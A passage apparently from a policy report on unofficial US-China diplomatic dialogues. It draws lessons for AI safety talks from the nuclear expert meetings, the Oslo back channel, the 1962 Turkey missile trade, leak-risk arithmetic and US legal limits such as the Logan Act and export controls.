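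Separately, committees from the US National Academies and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, which had been meeting since 1988, addressed the problem in writing. In 2006 they began an unclassified glossary of nuclear terms in English and Chinese. Reviewers from both countries checked the drafts, and the committees published the glossary simultaneously in Washington and Beijing in 2008. The work relied on relationships the committees had built over the 18 years before it began.

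Experts who agreed on a translation sometimes still disagreed about the concept. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, says that definitions improved the discussions considerably, but that experts continued to dispute some important terms and neither government had officially defined "strategic stability". Some Chinese experts blamed the lack of an American definition for Beijing's refusal to hold official talks on the subject. The AI dialogue has the same weakness, since neither government has publicly defined "incident".

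### What the Americans learned

Wheeler studied what such talks could teach the United States about Chinese forces, as part of a congressionally mandated assessment of China's nuclear programme. Wheeler concluded that the talks' contribution was "modest and slow". Chinese participants were expert at avoiding questions, Beijing was reluctant to send its best-informed strategists, and the meetings were repetitive. The talks would not give the United States information that China wanted to withhold.

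The talks were better at revealing how Chinese experts reasoned. In 2008 the American participants learned that Beijing had reviewed its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. According to Roberts, they heard that the leadership had considered dropping the promise or attaching conditions, and had decided to rely on better weapons before building many more.

The talks also showed why an American reassurance had failed. Washington had repeatedly said, accurately, that its missile defences were too limited to stop a large Chinese attack. Chinese experts replied that China planned only to retaliate with the few missiles that survived an American first strike, and that even a limited shield might stop those. Missile defences had posed the same problem in the Cold War.

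Chinese speakers also explained that they worried about the SM-3, an interceptor that American warships carry, because ships with advanced versions could sail close to the American coast and shoot down Chinese missiles there. Most of the Americans had not thought of this, because the US Navy did not usually expect to station those ships near home.

China received more information than it gave. Santoro and Gromoll still judged that both countries benefited from the talks, because the US government had already published most of what the Americans said, while China publishes little about its nuclear forces.

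The talks were a poor guide to the size of China's arsenal. Chinese participants said that Beijing would not seek parity with the United States and that American fears of a "sprint" were unfounded. In 2021, evidence appeared that China was building more than a hundred new missile silos. Peach (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, puts the arsenal at about 600 warheads and says that analysts expect 1,000 by 2030. That would still leave China well behind the United States, which is consistent with the statement about parity. But it is hard to reconcile with what the Americans had been told for years, that China preferred better weapons to more of them.

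The Chinese experts may have been misleading their guests, or their leaders may have changed the policy without consulting them. Roberts does not settle which, but found that Chinese experts and decision-makers were sometimes far apart. Experts can explain the reasons for a policy accurately and still be wrong about how long it will last. That matters for AI because a company or a government can change its plans in months.

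### Official talks that did not last

Roberts's collection and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describe repeated attempts to start an official nuclear dialogue.

| Year | What the governments did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue | China proved reluctant to hold it |
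| 2006 | Presidents Bush and Hu agreed to start a dialogue | The two defence ministries held one experts' meeting, in April 2008, and a second never took place |
| About 2011 | The Obama administration invited China to regular talks on strategic stability | It was still waiting for an answer in 2013, and the talks never began |
| 2023 | Officials met in November to discuss arms control | China declined to continue |
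| 2026 | Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks | Their statement set out no steps |

American arms sales to Taiwan interrupted the official contacts after both the 2008 and the 2023 meetings. The unofficial meetings usually went ahead after such sales without much delay. For a decade or more, political disputes affected them less, probably because cancelling a conference of experts is a weaker protest than cancelling a meeting between governments.

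That protection failed in 2018. The Chinese side postponed that year's Beijing meeting, citing new US sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department and its chief. Chinese participants also had more trouble getting US visas, and several complained of harassment at US airports. No officers from the missile force, by then called the Rocket Force, attended the 2019 meeting in Hawaii, and Beijing did not host a meeting that year either. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency gave the Chinese organisers until March 2020 to set a date. When they did not, the agency ended the programme.

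Roberts gives several reasons for the decision. Each meeting seemed to produce fewer new insights, and the agency wanted to spend its money on talks among American allies and partners. American officials had also warned for years that they would stop supporting the dialogue unless China agreed to official talks, and now felt they had to carry out the threat. At a review in September 2020, Chinese participants mainly blamed the Trump administration's combative approach.

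### Floating ideas after 2022

An attempt to restore military contacts went better. Beijing cut off direct military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran was then the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she recalls that the Americans used Track II meetings to float ideas about which subjects renewed military talks might cover and how senior the participants should be. "And then we took it back into the formal channels," she said. Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks at their summit in California in November 2023.

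Beran is about to become president of an organisation that runs Track II dialogues, and the two governments might have reached the same agreement without those dialogues. But her account describes how officials could use such meetings to find out which arrangements Beijing might accept, without making a formal proposal that it could reject.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. The governments had held military talks before, so the experts only had to discuss how to restart them. Beran could take what she heard straight into official negotiations, and Kaye found that most dialogues lack such a well-placed official. The nuclear experts, by contrast, were trying to persuade Beijing to begin something it had avoided for years.

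### The nuclear talks since 2024

Unofficial in-person nuclear talks resumed in Shanghai in March 2024 on a much smaller scale. The American side had six delegates, according to NEXTA's *US and Beijing hold talks on ‘nuclear’ issue*, which summarises a Reuters report. The Americans asked whether China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates said they were "absolutely convinced" that China would win without nuclear weapons, The Japan Times (2024) reported. This was meant to reassure, but it left open what China would do if it were losing.

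Liu Chong, a Chinese participant, came away thinking that earlier understandings were weakening. His article, translated in Thomas's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, gives the example of mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack by the other. In the old dialogue, senior Americans had readily called this an "objective fact", but explained that no president could say so in public. In Shanghai, a well-known American scholar said that the United States could accept retaliation with a few Chinese warheads, but not with dozens or hundreds. A new delegate could redefine the earlier understanding because no government had ever endorsed it.

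Other groups have continued these talks. In July 2025 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Harvard University and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences held a Track II meeting in Shanghai. The Chinese participants said people in China now saw the country's existing arsenal as too small even for minimum deterrence, the policy of having just enough weapons to discourage an attack. The American delegation briefed the State Department when it got home. In November 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research group in Washington, took former senior US officials to Beijing to discuss how to prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, according to NTI.

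American officials told the Wall Street Journal in September 2026 that the two governments had also been quietly discussing China's growing arsenal and an American allegation that China secretly tested a small nuclear device in June 2020. CNN then reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, similar to the exchanges of the 1990s. Senior Chinese officials denied making the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

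At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin announced a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the dialogue useful but "woefully insufficient". He points out that the five original nuclear powers have held such talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

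The three-way format matches a suggestion that several Chinese participants made years earlier in the Pacific Forum dialogue. They said Beijing might find it easier to accept narrow forms of verification in talks that included Russia, because China would not appear to be giving in to American pressure. Xi's remarks before the summit also left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. There is no sign that the old dialogue led to the new one, and nuclear weapons were apparently on the agenda because Trump insisted. But the Chinese experts may have correctly described what their government could accept.

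### Preparation or substitute

American officials came to suspect that Beijing liked the unofficial dialogue because it made official talks unnecessary. Chinese participants eventually argued that the governments did not need to meet because the experts already met regularly and successfully. In 2010 Washington tried to make official talks more attractive by offering a detailed briefing on its new nuclear strategy only in a government meeting. China declined. Santoro and Gromoll thought Beijing was confident it could get the information elsewhere.

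However, China was reluctant before the dialogue began. Beijing was already avoiding the talks agreed in 1997, seven years before the experts first met. It also had reasons unrelated to the dialogue. As the weaker nuclear power, it expected Washington to press for details about its forces, and it thought secrecy helped those forces survive an attack. It also did not want nuclear weapons to dominate its relationship with Washington, as they had dominated Moscow's.

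Ending the dialogue in 2020 was a rough test of the suspicion that unofficial meetings allowed Beijing to refuse official talks. If they had, Beijing should have become more willing to talk officially once they stopped. The two governments did not meet on arms control for more than three and a half years, and then met only once. The pandemic and the general collapse in relations make this a poor test. Beijing may also have been more flexible than Washington thought. Zhang (2024), in *How to Make Nuclear Dialogue Happen*, says China was willing in 2019 to consider a two-way dialogue on strategic security and arms control, but the Trump administration, which wanted China to join its negotiations with Russia, did not respond positively. Even so, there is little sign that ending the unofficial dialogue gave Washington any leverage.

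There is a stronger case that the unofficial talks helped prepare for official ones, although neither government made much use of that preparation. By the mid-2010s several Chinese participants openly supported official talks. Roberts thought that the expert community's advice to accept the American invitation was apparently unanimous, but the Communist Party's leaders rejected it. One participant complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". American policy adapted little either. Roberts found that Washington had not changed its reassurances about missile defence or answered China's question about mutual vulnerability. The unofficial dialogue was probably a convenient excuse for Beijing to refuse official talks rather than its real reason.

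Experts still disagree about whether such a dialogue is worthwhile when official talks are out of reach. Santoro wrote in 2022 that it would be "almost pointless" to revive the nuclear meetings unless both sides were clear that official talks were the goal. The Chinese participants in the 2020 review thought the Americans had given up something useful by holding out for official talks. The AI dialogue of September 2026 removes part of that dispute, because Washington already has an official forum and does not need expert meetings to obtain one. The experts can work on the definitions and technical questions that the official sessions have not reached, provided that someone in each government wants the answers.

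## Secrecy and leaks

Confidential channels can differ in whom they keep information from and why. The experts in the old US-China nuclear dialogue issued a press release after each meeting and agreed only not to quote each other by name, while Kissinger hid his trip to Beijing from most of his own government. More secrecy usually lets people say more, but it also makes it harder to act openly on what they said.

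### Why leaders negotiate in secret

Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, asked why Israeli and Palestinian leaders kept opening secret channels alongside their public talks. He interviewed negotiators from both sides and concluded that secrecy helps leaders manage four kinds of uncertainty.

One reason to keep talks secret is that starting them openly can be politically risky. A government that has demanded a ceasefire before any talks looks weak if it attends without one, and meeting an enemy can look like recognising it. Israel outlawed contact with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), yet Israeli and PLO officials were meeting secretly from 1985. Leaders also worry about "spoilers", people who would try to wreck an agreement, and secrecy keeps them from organising against the talks.

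Secrecy can also help each side learn what the other really wants. Negotiators with an audience stick to their maximum demands, because any concession looks like weakness. In private they can explore a concession without making it. Secret negotiators also tend to be closer to the leader than ordinary diplomats are, so they have more freedom to depart from the official position. Nobody knows in advance whether talks will succeed, and if they fail in secret, a leader can deny that they took place.

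The Oslo talks are the standard example of secrecy helping a negotiation. Public talks in Washington had produced no agreement in two years when Israel and the PLO opened a secret channel in Norway in early 1993. By August they had agreed to recognise each other and had settled a timetable for further negotiations. Wanis-St. John gives the secret channel much of the credit because the leaders and the conflict were the same. But the negotiators were also different, because Israel had kept the PLO out of the Washington delegation.

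### Can anyone believe a private promise?

Many theorists have argued that leaders make a threat believable by issuing it in public, because their own citizens will punish them if they back down. Private statements seem less credible because they don't expose leaders to the same risk.

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, points out that the leader receiving a threat must also answer to citizens at home. A public threat commits the sender but humiliates a rival who gives in. A private threat is less believable but easier to comply with. In Kurizaki's model these effects can offset each other, so that a private threat works as well as a fully credible public one. His example is a dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada.

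*Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) explains how a secret promise to an enemy can be credible. A leader who secretly promises something that people at home would hate gives the enemy the means to cause a scandal, and taking that risk is some evidence of sincerity. The paper's two cases are Oslo and Nixon's secret assurances to China in 1972. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is the Secret Agreement between the United States and China*, the assurances to China included promises about Taiwan, which Nixon and later President Carter hid from Congress and the public because they doubted that enough Americans would support them.

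Yarhi-Milo argues that a secret promise can be credible because the other side could hurt the leader who made it by revealing it. This threat is weaker when the promise is easy to deny. Trump has criticised AI regulation in public, so a private promise of safeguards might embarrass him if Beijing disclosed it. But he could deny making it, and his supporters would probably believe him over the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

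There is some evidence that officials listen to private statements. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, digitised more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963 and measured how the White House judged Soviet resolve each week. Private Soviet statements changed those judgements more than public ones did. Katagiri and Min attribute the difference to noise in the public statements. American monitors recorded over 10,700 public Soviet items about Berlin in those years, aimed at many audiences, while a private message had one reader and usually made one point. However, military and other material actions had more effect than either kind of statement, and the effect of both kinds was small.

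### The bill for Oslo

Wanis-St. John's main conclusion is that secrecy makes agreements easier to reach and harder to carry out. The Oslo negotiators, for example, had left out the Israeli army. According to one of the Palestinian negotiators, its commanders then took a harder line in the next round of talks, which dealt with withdrawal from Gaza and Jericho.

A small secret team negotiated the larger agreement of September 1995 over nine months, moving between cities and hotels to avoid the press. The team's understandings did not always reach the public delegations, each of about a hundred people, that had to work out the details. Uri Savir, the chief Israeli negotiator, later spoke of "a detachment from public opinion". Opposition grew on both sides, and about five weeks after the signing an Israeli opponent of the peace process killed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. Another secret team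 had just finished drafting terms for a permanent settlement, but neither side then thought it could show the draft to its public.

Running both an open and a secret channel also caused mistrust between the negotiators. Saeb Erekat, who negotiated for the PLO in both, complained that when the Israelis disliked his answers in the open talks, they asked one of his colleagues in the secret ones.

Wanis-St. John argues that secrecy becomes less useful with repeated use and eventually does more harm than good, because each hidden deal gives excluded groups another reason to organise, and their opposition drives leaders back to secret talks. In *Back-Channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, Pruitt (2008) similarly warns that heavy use of back channels can produce weak agreements with too narrow a base of support, but thinks leaders can avoid this by taking the time to build a broad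 coalition.

It is hard to know how much of the violence secrecy caused. Israelis and Palestinians had many other reasons to oppose the agreements, which postponed the hardest questions for years, and opponents would have fought a publicly negotiated deal too. Wanis-St. John limits the claim mostly to agreements that the parties carry out in stages. He recommends using secrecy early and then gradually reducing it. That seems sensible for AI as well, since an agreement to report incidents would depend on companies and agencies that had no part in a secret negotiation.

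### Four levels of confidentiality

Organisers can choose how much to hide.

| Level | What outsiders can learn | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House Rule | The ideas, but not who voiced them or who attended | People who depart from their government's or employer's position | Outsiders cannot judge how much weight a remark deserves |
| Undisclosed participants | That a meeting took place, and perhaps its subject | People who would face criticism merely for attending | Nobody outside can check whether the right people were there |
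| Undisclosed meeting | Nothing, unless someone reveals it | Leaders who have publicly refused to talk | Time to prepare allies, officials and the public |
| No written record | Nothing that anyone can prove | Leaders who may need to deny a promise | An exact text that both sides, and their successors, can consult |

The Chatham House Rule forbids participants to name each other, but it relies on their good faith, and in a small field it conceals less than people expect. If only one person in the room has run an AI laboratory, anyone who later hears a remark about running one can tell who made it. The rule also does little to hide who attended if the organisers advertise the event or post a group photograph. Organisers who want to keep attendance secret need to withhold the guest list and keep photographers away.

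Another disadvantage of keeping a meeting secret is that its discovery becomes news, as happened after American and Chinese AI experts met quietly in Geneva in 2023. Critics who would have ignored a routine conference announcement will ask what the participants were hiding.

Keeping no written record is the most extreme option, and it is dangerous when governments change. Nixon's promises to China were secret, but note-takers had recorded them word for word. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, went through more than a thousand pages of transcripts, told Carter what Nixon had pledged, and flew to Beijing in May 1978 to say that the United States would honour those pledges. Without the transcripts, he would have had to rely on someone's account of what Nixon had promised.

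### The missiles in Turkey, 1962

In October 1962 the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and the United States was close to attacking them. On the evening of the 27th, President Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. The United States publicly offered not to invade Cuba if the missiles were removed. Robert Kennedy added privately that the United States would also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within four or five months, as long as nobody announced it. NATO had formally approved those missiles, and he said a public trade would tear the alliance apart.

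Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted and tried to get the promise about the Jupiters in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed his letter back. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* that Kennedy said such letters might surface one day and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. Kennedy instead gave his word and named two officials who would confirm it. He also reminded Dobrynin that the president had kept an earlier oral promise about withdrawing American troops from Thailand. The Jupiters came out in April 1963. The Air Force generals who dismantled them did not know about the deal, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

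Documents and memoirs collected by the National Security Archive show how well the secret held. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, counted nine people in the room when the president approved the message, and wrote in 1988 that as far as he knew none of them had told anyone. Khrushchev's memoirs stated the trade flatly in 1974, but the secret survived another 15 years because former American officials kept denying that it was a deal, and readers had no signed letter to disprove the denials. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, who had edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, admitted to cutting a "very explicit" reference to the trade.

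The understanding also left more of a written record than the Kennedys intended. Dobrynin cabled a full account to Moscow the same night, and Robert Kennedy kept a diary. Historians would know much less without these records, because the participants' memories differ. Khrushchev recalled a warning that the American military might overthrow the president, but Dobrynin's cable mentions only generals who were "itching for a fight". Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought that Robert Kennedy was to pass on the news about Turkey as information, not as a pledge. Rusk phoned him to stress the point, but Kennedy was already with Dobrynin. Three days later Dobrynin recorded a confirmed "understanding". The Jupiters were removed before the difference led to a dispute.

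*The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (National Security Archive, 2022) describes the active deception required to hide the trade. Kennedy told three former presidents that he had made no deal. He also secretly edited a magazine article that attacked Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, for wanting to trade bases. Stevenson had been the first adviser to urge Kennedy to consider the trade he later made. The same article gave the public its lasting account of the crisis, in which the two sides stood "eyeball to eyeball" and the Soviets blinked.

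Peter Kornbluh, who runs the Archive's Cuba project, says that the cover-up deprived scholars, policymakers "and even presidents" of the truth. Lyndon Johnson, who became president 13 months later, is not on Bundy's list of people in the room. Nobody can measure what this did to later American policy, but a leader who thought Kennedy had won by refusing to bargain would have had a reason to refuse too. The secrecy was probably justified at first, because the alternative may have been nuclear war. Keeping it up for a quarter of a century is harder to justify, and two governments could avoid that by agreeing at the start on a date for disclosure.

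### The Taliban envoy, 2011

In autumn 2010, American officials met secretly outside Munich with Tayyab Agha, an aide to the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar. Germany had brokered the meeting, which *A Decade In The Making* (Bezhan, 2019) calls a turning point in the Afghan war.

Secrecy made it hard for the Americans to check who they were dealing with. Earlier that year, an impostor had convinced American and British authorities that he was a Taliban negotiator, according to KUNC's *The Taliban's Likely Negotiator With The U.S* (2011). Agha dispelled some of the doubt by telling the Americans that a coded reference to the talks would appear on a Taliban-linked website, and it did.

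They met at least twice more in the spring of 2011. On 26 May, *U.S. Has Held Meetings With Aide to Taliban Leader, Officials Say* (Gall and Khapalwak, 2011) named him in the New York Times. An American official emailed colleagues, "A-Rod story is public," apparently using a code name.

*Afghan gov't torpedoes secret US-Taliban talks* (CBS News, 2011), an Associated Press investigation, traced the leak to somebody in the presidential palace in Kabul. President Hamid Karzai, America's ally in the war, feared that a deal between Washington and the Taliban would undermine him. American officials disagreed about how much he was personally to blame. Agha went into hiding in Europe, afraid of reprisals if he returned to Pakistan, whose government had also not known about the talks, and the Americans had no direct contact with him for months. They had been discussing the release of a captured American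 soldier, and had offered not to block a Taliban office in a third country.

Porter (2011) suspected at the time that Washington was using the talks to sow distrust between the Taliban and Pakistan, so the publicity might have suited American aims. American officials later expressed anger about the leak to the Associated Press, which makes this less likely. The leak also did not end Agha's work as an envoy. He headed the Taliban's office in Qatar when it opened, according to an introduction to Gopal (2011), in *The Taleban in Qatar (1)*.

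In both 1962 and 2011, the United States negotiated without an ally whose interests were at stake. Kennedy's advisers agreed to tell nobody outside the room, so Turkey had nothing to leak. Karzai and others in Kabul knew about the meetings with Agha, had no part in them and expected to lose from them, which gave them a motive to leak. A private US-China understanding on AI would also have opponents who might leak it, perhaps an American company that expected new obligations or an official who thought the talks would weaken export controls.

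A Tufts University report on a talk about the Ukraine negotiations warns that half-secret diplomacy invites false leaks as well as true ones. It also warns that a mediator who has promised discretion cannot tell the public who is obstructing the talks, and so gets blamed for the lack of progress.

### The odds of a leak

A calculation with invented numbers shows why organisers keep groups small. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. For n people over t years, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98^(n × t), which falls as the group grows.

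- With 24 people over three years, that is 0.98⁷², or about 23%, so the chance of a leak is about 77%.
- With six people over three years, it is 0.98¹⁸, or about 70%, so the chance of a leak is about 30%.

By the same formula, Bundy's nine people had only about a 3% chance of keeping their secret from 1962 to 1988, even allowing for the three who died. The 2% figure is probably far too high for loyal colleagues with a shared interest in silence, though they may have been lucky.

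The least realistic assumption is that people leak independently. A lost election or a quarrel over policy makes everyone in a group more likely to talk at the same time. Suppose nine groups in ten are harmonious, with a 1% yearly risk per person, and the tenth is divided, with a risk of 11%. The average risk is still 2%, but the chance of a leak from 24 people over three years falls from 77% to about 56%, because many of the leaks now occur in groups that would have leaked anyway. A divided group of that size is almost certain to leak, and will probably do so during the quarrel, when a leak does the most harm.

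People also differ in their motives. If the group of six added one person who expects to lose from the talks and has a 50% chance of leaking within three years, the overall risk of a leak would rise from 30% to 65%. Adding a dozen ordinary members instead would raise it only slightly more.

Many participants brief officials at home, so other people usually know about the dialogue too. If each of the 24 people tells just two others, 72 people know, and the chance of a leak within three years is about 99%. The organisers of an expert dialogue that reaches decision-makers should therefore expect its existence to become public, and would do better to prepare an explanation than to rely on silence.

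### Leaks and spies

Espionage is a different problem from public disclosure, because an intelligence service that bugs a hotel room normally keeps quiet about it to protect its methods. A channel can therefore stay out of the newspapers for years while officials in both capitals read transcripts of every session.

This hardly matters when the other government already knows the secret or is meant to know it. Kennedy agreed with Moscow to remove US missiles from Turkey and hid the agreement from American voters and NATO allies. A president who wanted to explore AI safeguards would likewise be hiding it mainly from critics at home. Both governments also tend to know when experts meet, since participants on both sides usually report back.

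Spying may even help a little, because Chinese officials might believe a conversation they overheard between American delegates more readily than a statement made to them directly. But experienced delegates expect to be bugged and can stage such conversations.

Secrets that one government wants to keep from the other are much less safe. Each has reason to steal the other delegation's fallback position and the mediator's notes. The mediator in Hörner and his co-authors' model could not keep each side uncertain about the other if either could read its files. A small neutral state would struggle to protect such files from both American and Chinese intelligence. A third country's spies might also obtain them, and that country, unlike the two governments, might want to publish them.

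The contents of a frontier model, or the details of an unrepaired weakness in one, are the hardest information to protect. Once an American engineer describes them to a Chinese colleague, the Chinese government may learn them in an ordinary debriefing of that colleague. The Chatham House Rule would not prevent this, because it conceals only the engineer's identity.

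## Government permission, law and legitimacy

Governments influence unofficial talks by deciding who may attend them. Kaye found that people close to power can reach ministers but speak less freely. The other side may also assume that officials approved their words, which gives those words more weight and makes them harder to disown. Retired professors can propose almost anything because their proposals don't start a negotiation, as a deputy minister's would.

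The Oslo talks of 1993 moved from one end of this scale to the other in eight months.

### How the Oslo talks became official

*Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks* (Waage, 2005) describes how the secret channel between Israel and the PLO began under the cover of a Norwegian research institute. The channel ran alongside the stalled public talks in Washington. Israel's parliament had repealed its ban on contact with the PLO only the day before the first meeting.

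| Date in 1993 | Who spoke for Israel | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Two academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak | They met three PLO officials, led by Ahmad Qurai, known as Abu Ala |
| March | The same two | The group finished a draft declaration of principles |
| May | Uri Savir, the top civil servant in the Foreign Ministry | Israel began its first formal negotiations with the PLO |
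| Early July | Savir and Yoel Singer, a longtime army lawyer | Singer presented a new Israeli draft |
| 18 August | Foreign Minister Shimon Peres, through his Norwegian counterpart | They settled the last points with the PLO leader, Yasser Arafat, by telephone |
| 13 September | Peres, with Prime Minister Rabin beside him | Israel and the PLO signed in Washington |

At first the PLO sent officials, while Israel sent scholars, whom it could disown. According to Waage, the deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, was the only Israeli official who knew about the first meeting, and Peres and Rabin heard about it afterwards. Makovsky's *Making Peace with the PLO* offers evidence that Rabin knew almost from the start, but the Palestinians could not tell whether he did.

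This vagueness was useful for a while because either side could withdraw anything it had proposed. An Israeli participant told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that they would "take an idea, play with it" because nothing was official. But by spring Abu Ala had spent months bargaining with people who could not commit Israel to anything, and in early May he threatened to leave unless Israel sent an official. Norway's new foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, had also begun to attend, which made it awkward for Israel to keep sending academics.

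The Palestinians got the official they wanted, but Singer removed much of the March draft, including provisions to send unresolved disputes to binding arbitration, put Gaza under a temporary international trusteeship and bring East Jerusalem into the area of Palestinian self-rule. The PLO answered with 26 demands of its own, and the talks nearly collapsed before Savir offered mutual recognition if the PLO accepted Israel's text.

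The academics had helped to convince both leaderships that a deal was possible, but their wording bound nobody. Government lawyers would probably treat a definition of an AI incident drafted by scholars as non-binding too, and the scholars would probably get little credit for it. Hirschfeld and Pundak were not invited to the signing ceremony, according to Ynetnews, and Peres's book mentioned them only as "Israel's unofficial representatives".

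### An accord the public had no part in

Waage's main criticism of Oslo is that friendly hospitality hid a huge difference in power. The Norwegians gave both delegations the same cars, hotel rooms and speaking time. But Norway could neither reward nor threaten Israel, so when the talks stalled it pressed the Palestinians. Holst told Arafat that the PLO would never get a better deal, and told Peres where he thought Arafat might give way. On 18 August the Norwegians sat with Peres in Stockholm while Arafat, in Tunis, discussed legal wording by telephone in imperfect English.

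The secret channel also bypassed many of the people who would live under the accord. The Palestinian delegates in Washington came from the West Bank and Gaza, and they kept raising Israeli settlements and the legality of the occupation. Arafat controlled the team in Norway and could agree to postpone those subjects. Waage considers this flexibility one of the main reasons the secret talks moved forward. The same flexibility made it harder to claim that the accord represented the Palestinians it governed. Israel's parliament approved the accord by 61 votes to 50 ten days after the signing, when it could no longer change the text.

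The results of the Oslo talks did little to persuade the doubters. According to *Postscript to Oslo*, by 2008 the number of Israeli settlers had doubled, and Palestinians faced a separation wall and severe limits on movement. Waage also recounts in the article that the Norwegian government's files on the secret talks had disappeared from the archives, so Norwegians could not easily examine their government's role.

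Defenders of the Oslo channel can point to the failure of the open talks in Washington. Jan Egeland, then Norway's deputy foreign minister, argued that an imperfect peace was better than a perfect war. Israel would have been just as strong in public talks, so publicity might not have won the Palestinians better terms.

That defends the terms well, but it does not answer the complaint about consent. The leaders had to persuade both publics after they had settled the text, when opponents had already missed the chance to argue over it. An AI agreement would not divide anyone's homeland, but it could impose duties on companies and risks on citizens who did not hear of it until it was finished.

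### The Logan Act

Americans who discuss policy with foreign officials are sometimes told that they are breaking the Logan Act of 1799. The law forbids US citizens to communicate with a foreign government without US government authority if they intend to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US policy. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

In more than two centuries, prosecutors have charged two people under the Logan Act and convicted neither. They charged Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer, over an 1803 newspaper article favouring a western American state allied with France, and Jonas Levy over an 1851 letter to Mexico's president opposing a treaty. The Congressional Research Service also counts only these two cases. The government supported repealing the law in 1978, but the Justice Department's *The Logan Act* (2020), an opinion for the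 attorney general, concluded that it was still valid and enforceable.

Under the opinion, most expert meetings carry little legal risk. Newspaper columns and speeches do not count as communication with a government. Permission need not be formal. Officials have given it by inviting someone to join a mission or by approving a passport for a stated purpose.

The Justice Department reads "disputes or controversies" in the Logan Act to include matters that two governments are negotiating amicably. Since September 2026, those matters have included AI incidents. An American who privately urged Chinese officials to withhold cooperation until Washington eased its chip controls would therefore be closer to violating the Act than before the official dialogue existed. Explaining how to test a model would still be far from a violation.

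Organisers are much more likely to face political trouble than prison. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) warn in *International AI safety dialogues* that officials may see a meeting as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy. Telling the State Department beforehand reduces that risk, but the department can then no longer deny knowing about the meeting.

### Other American limits

Under US export controls, giving controlled technical information to a Chinese citizen can count as an export even if the conversation takes place in California. The rules do not cover published material or basic research that scientists intend to publish. Participants can therefore safely discuss a published testing method, but they may need a licence to share a company's unpublished engineering details.

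The government can also restrict access to a particular model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a 2026 order under export law that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic made a successor, Fable 5.2, generally available in November, so the restriction does not seem to apply to every new model. But an organiser planning a joint test months ahead cannot be sure that both delegations will still be allowed to use the model.

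In 2020 President Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military from entering on student or exchange visas, and President Biden kept the ban. Conference visitors normally travel on business visas, which the ban does not cover. Consular officers can still send an application in a sensitive field for extra security checks, which may not finish until after the conference. Guest and his co-authors suggest Singapore or Switzerland as venues because both have fairly good relations with Washington and Beijing. Chinese participants would not need an American visa for either.

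**Antitrust law.** The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors, including American AI labs, to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it contains no exception for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Comparing ways to test a model is unlikely to raise antitrust problems, but a promise by several labs to delay their next models could look like an agreement to restrict supply, whether or not a Chinese company joined.

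The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Companies can still ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Until it answers, their scientists would be wise to discuss what a safe release requires but not to agree on release dates.

Pentagon officials need permission to attend outside events. In July 2025 the department stopped them from taking part in research and think-tank events while it checked whether each one fitted the administration's values, according to The Hill's *Pentagon halts participation in research, think tank events*. That September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the halt with a vetting system. Under his memo, which Axios obtained, the department favours events with "broad audiences" and can turn down organisers it considers unprofessional.

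The Pentagon's limits on officials attending outside events remain in force. ABC News' *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks* (2026) reports that they kept Pentagon officials away from a security conference in Halifax in November, and quotes Senator Mike Rounds saying that officials have to ask before they "do think tanks and so forth". An off-the-record meeting of twenty people is very different from an event with a broad audience. Track II talks can go ahead with retired officers, whom the memo does not bind. Track 1.5 talks on military AI are much harder to arrange because the serving officials who matter most need approval to attend.

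Universities have their own reasons to be careful. In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 academic institutions to audit their research and financial ties to foreign entities within the month or risk losing eligibility for funding (Sampson 2026, *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions*). Such an audit gives a cautious dean a reason to refuse a professor permission to attend a dialogue, even though it does not forbid attendance.

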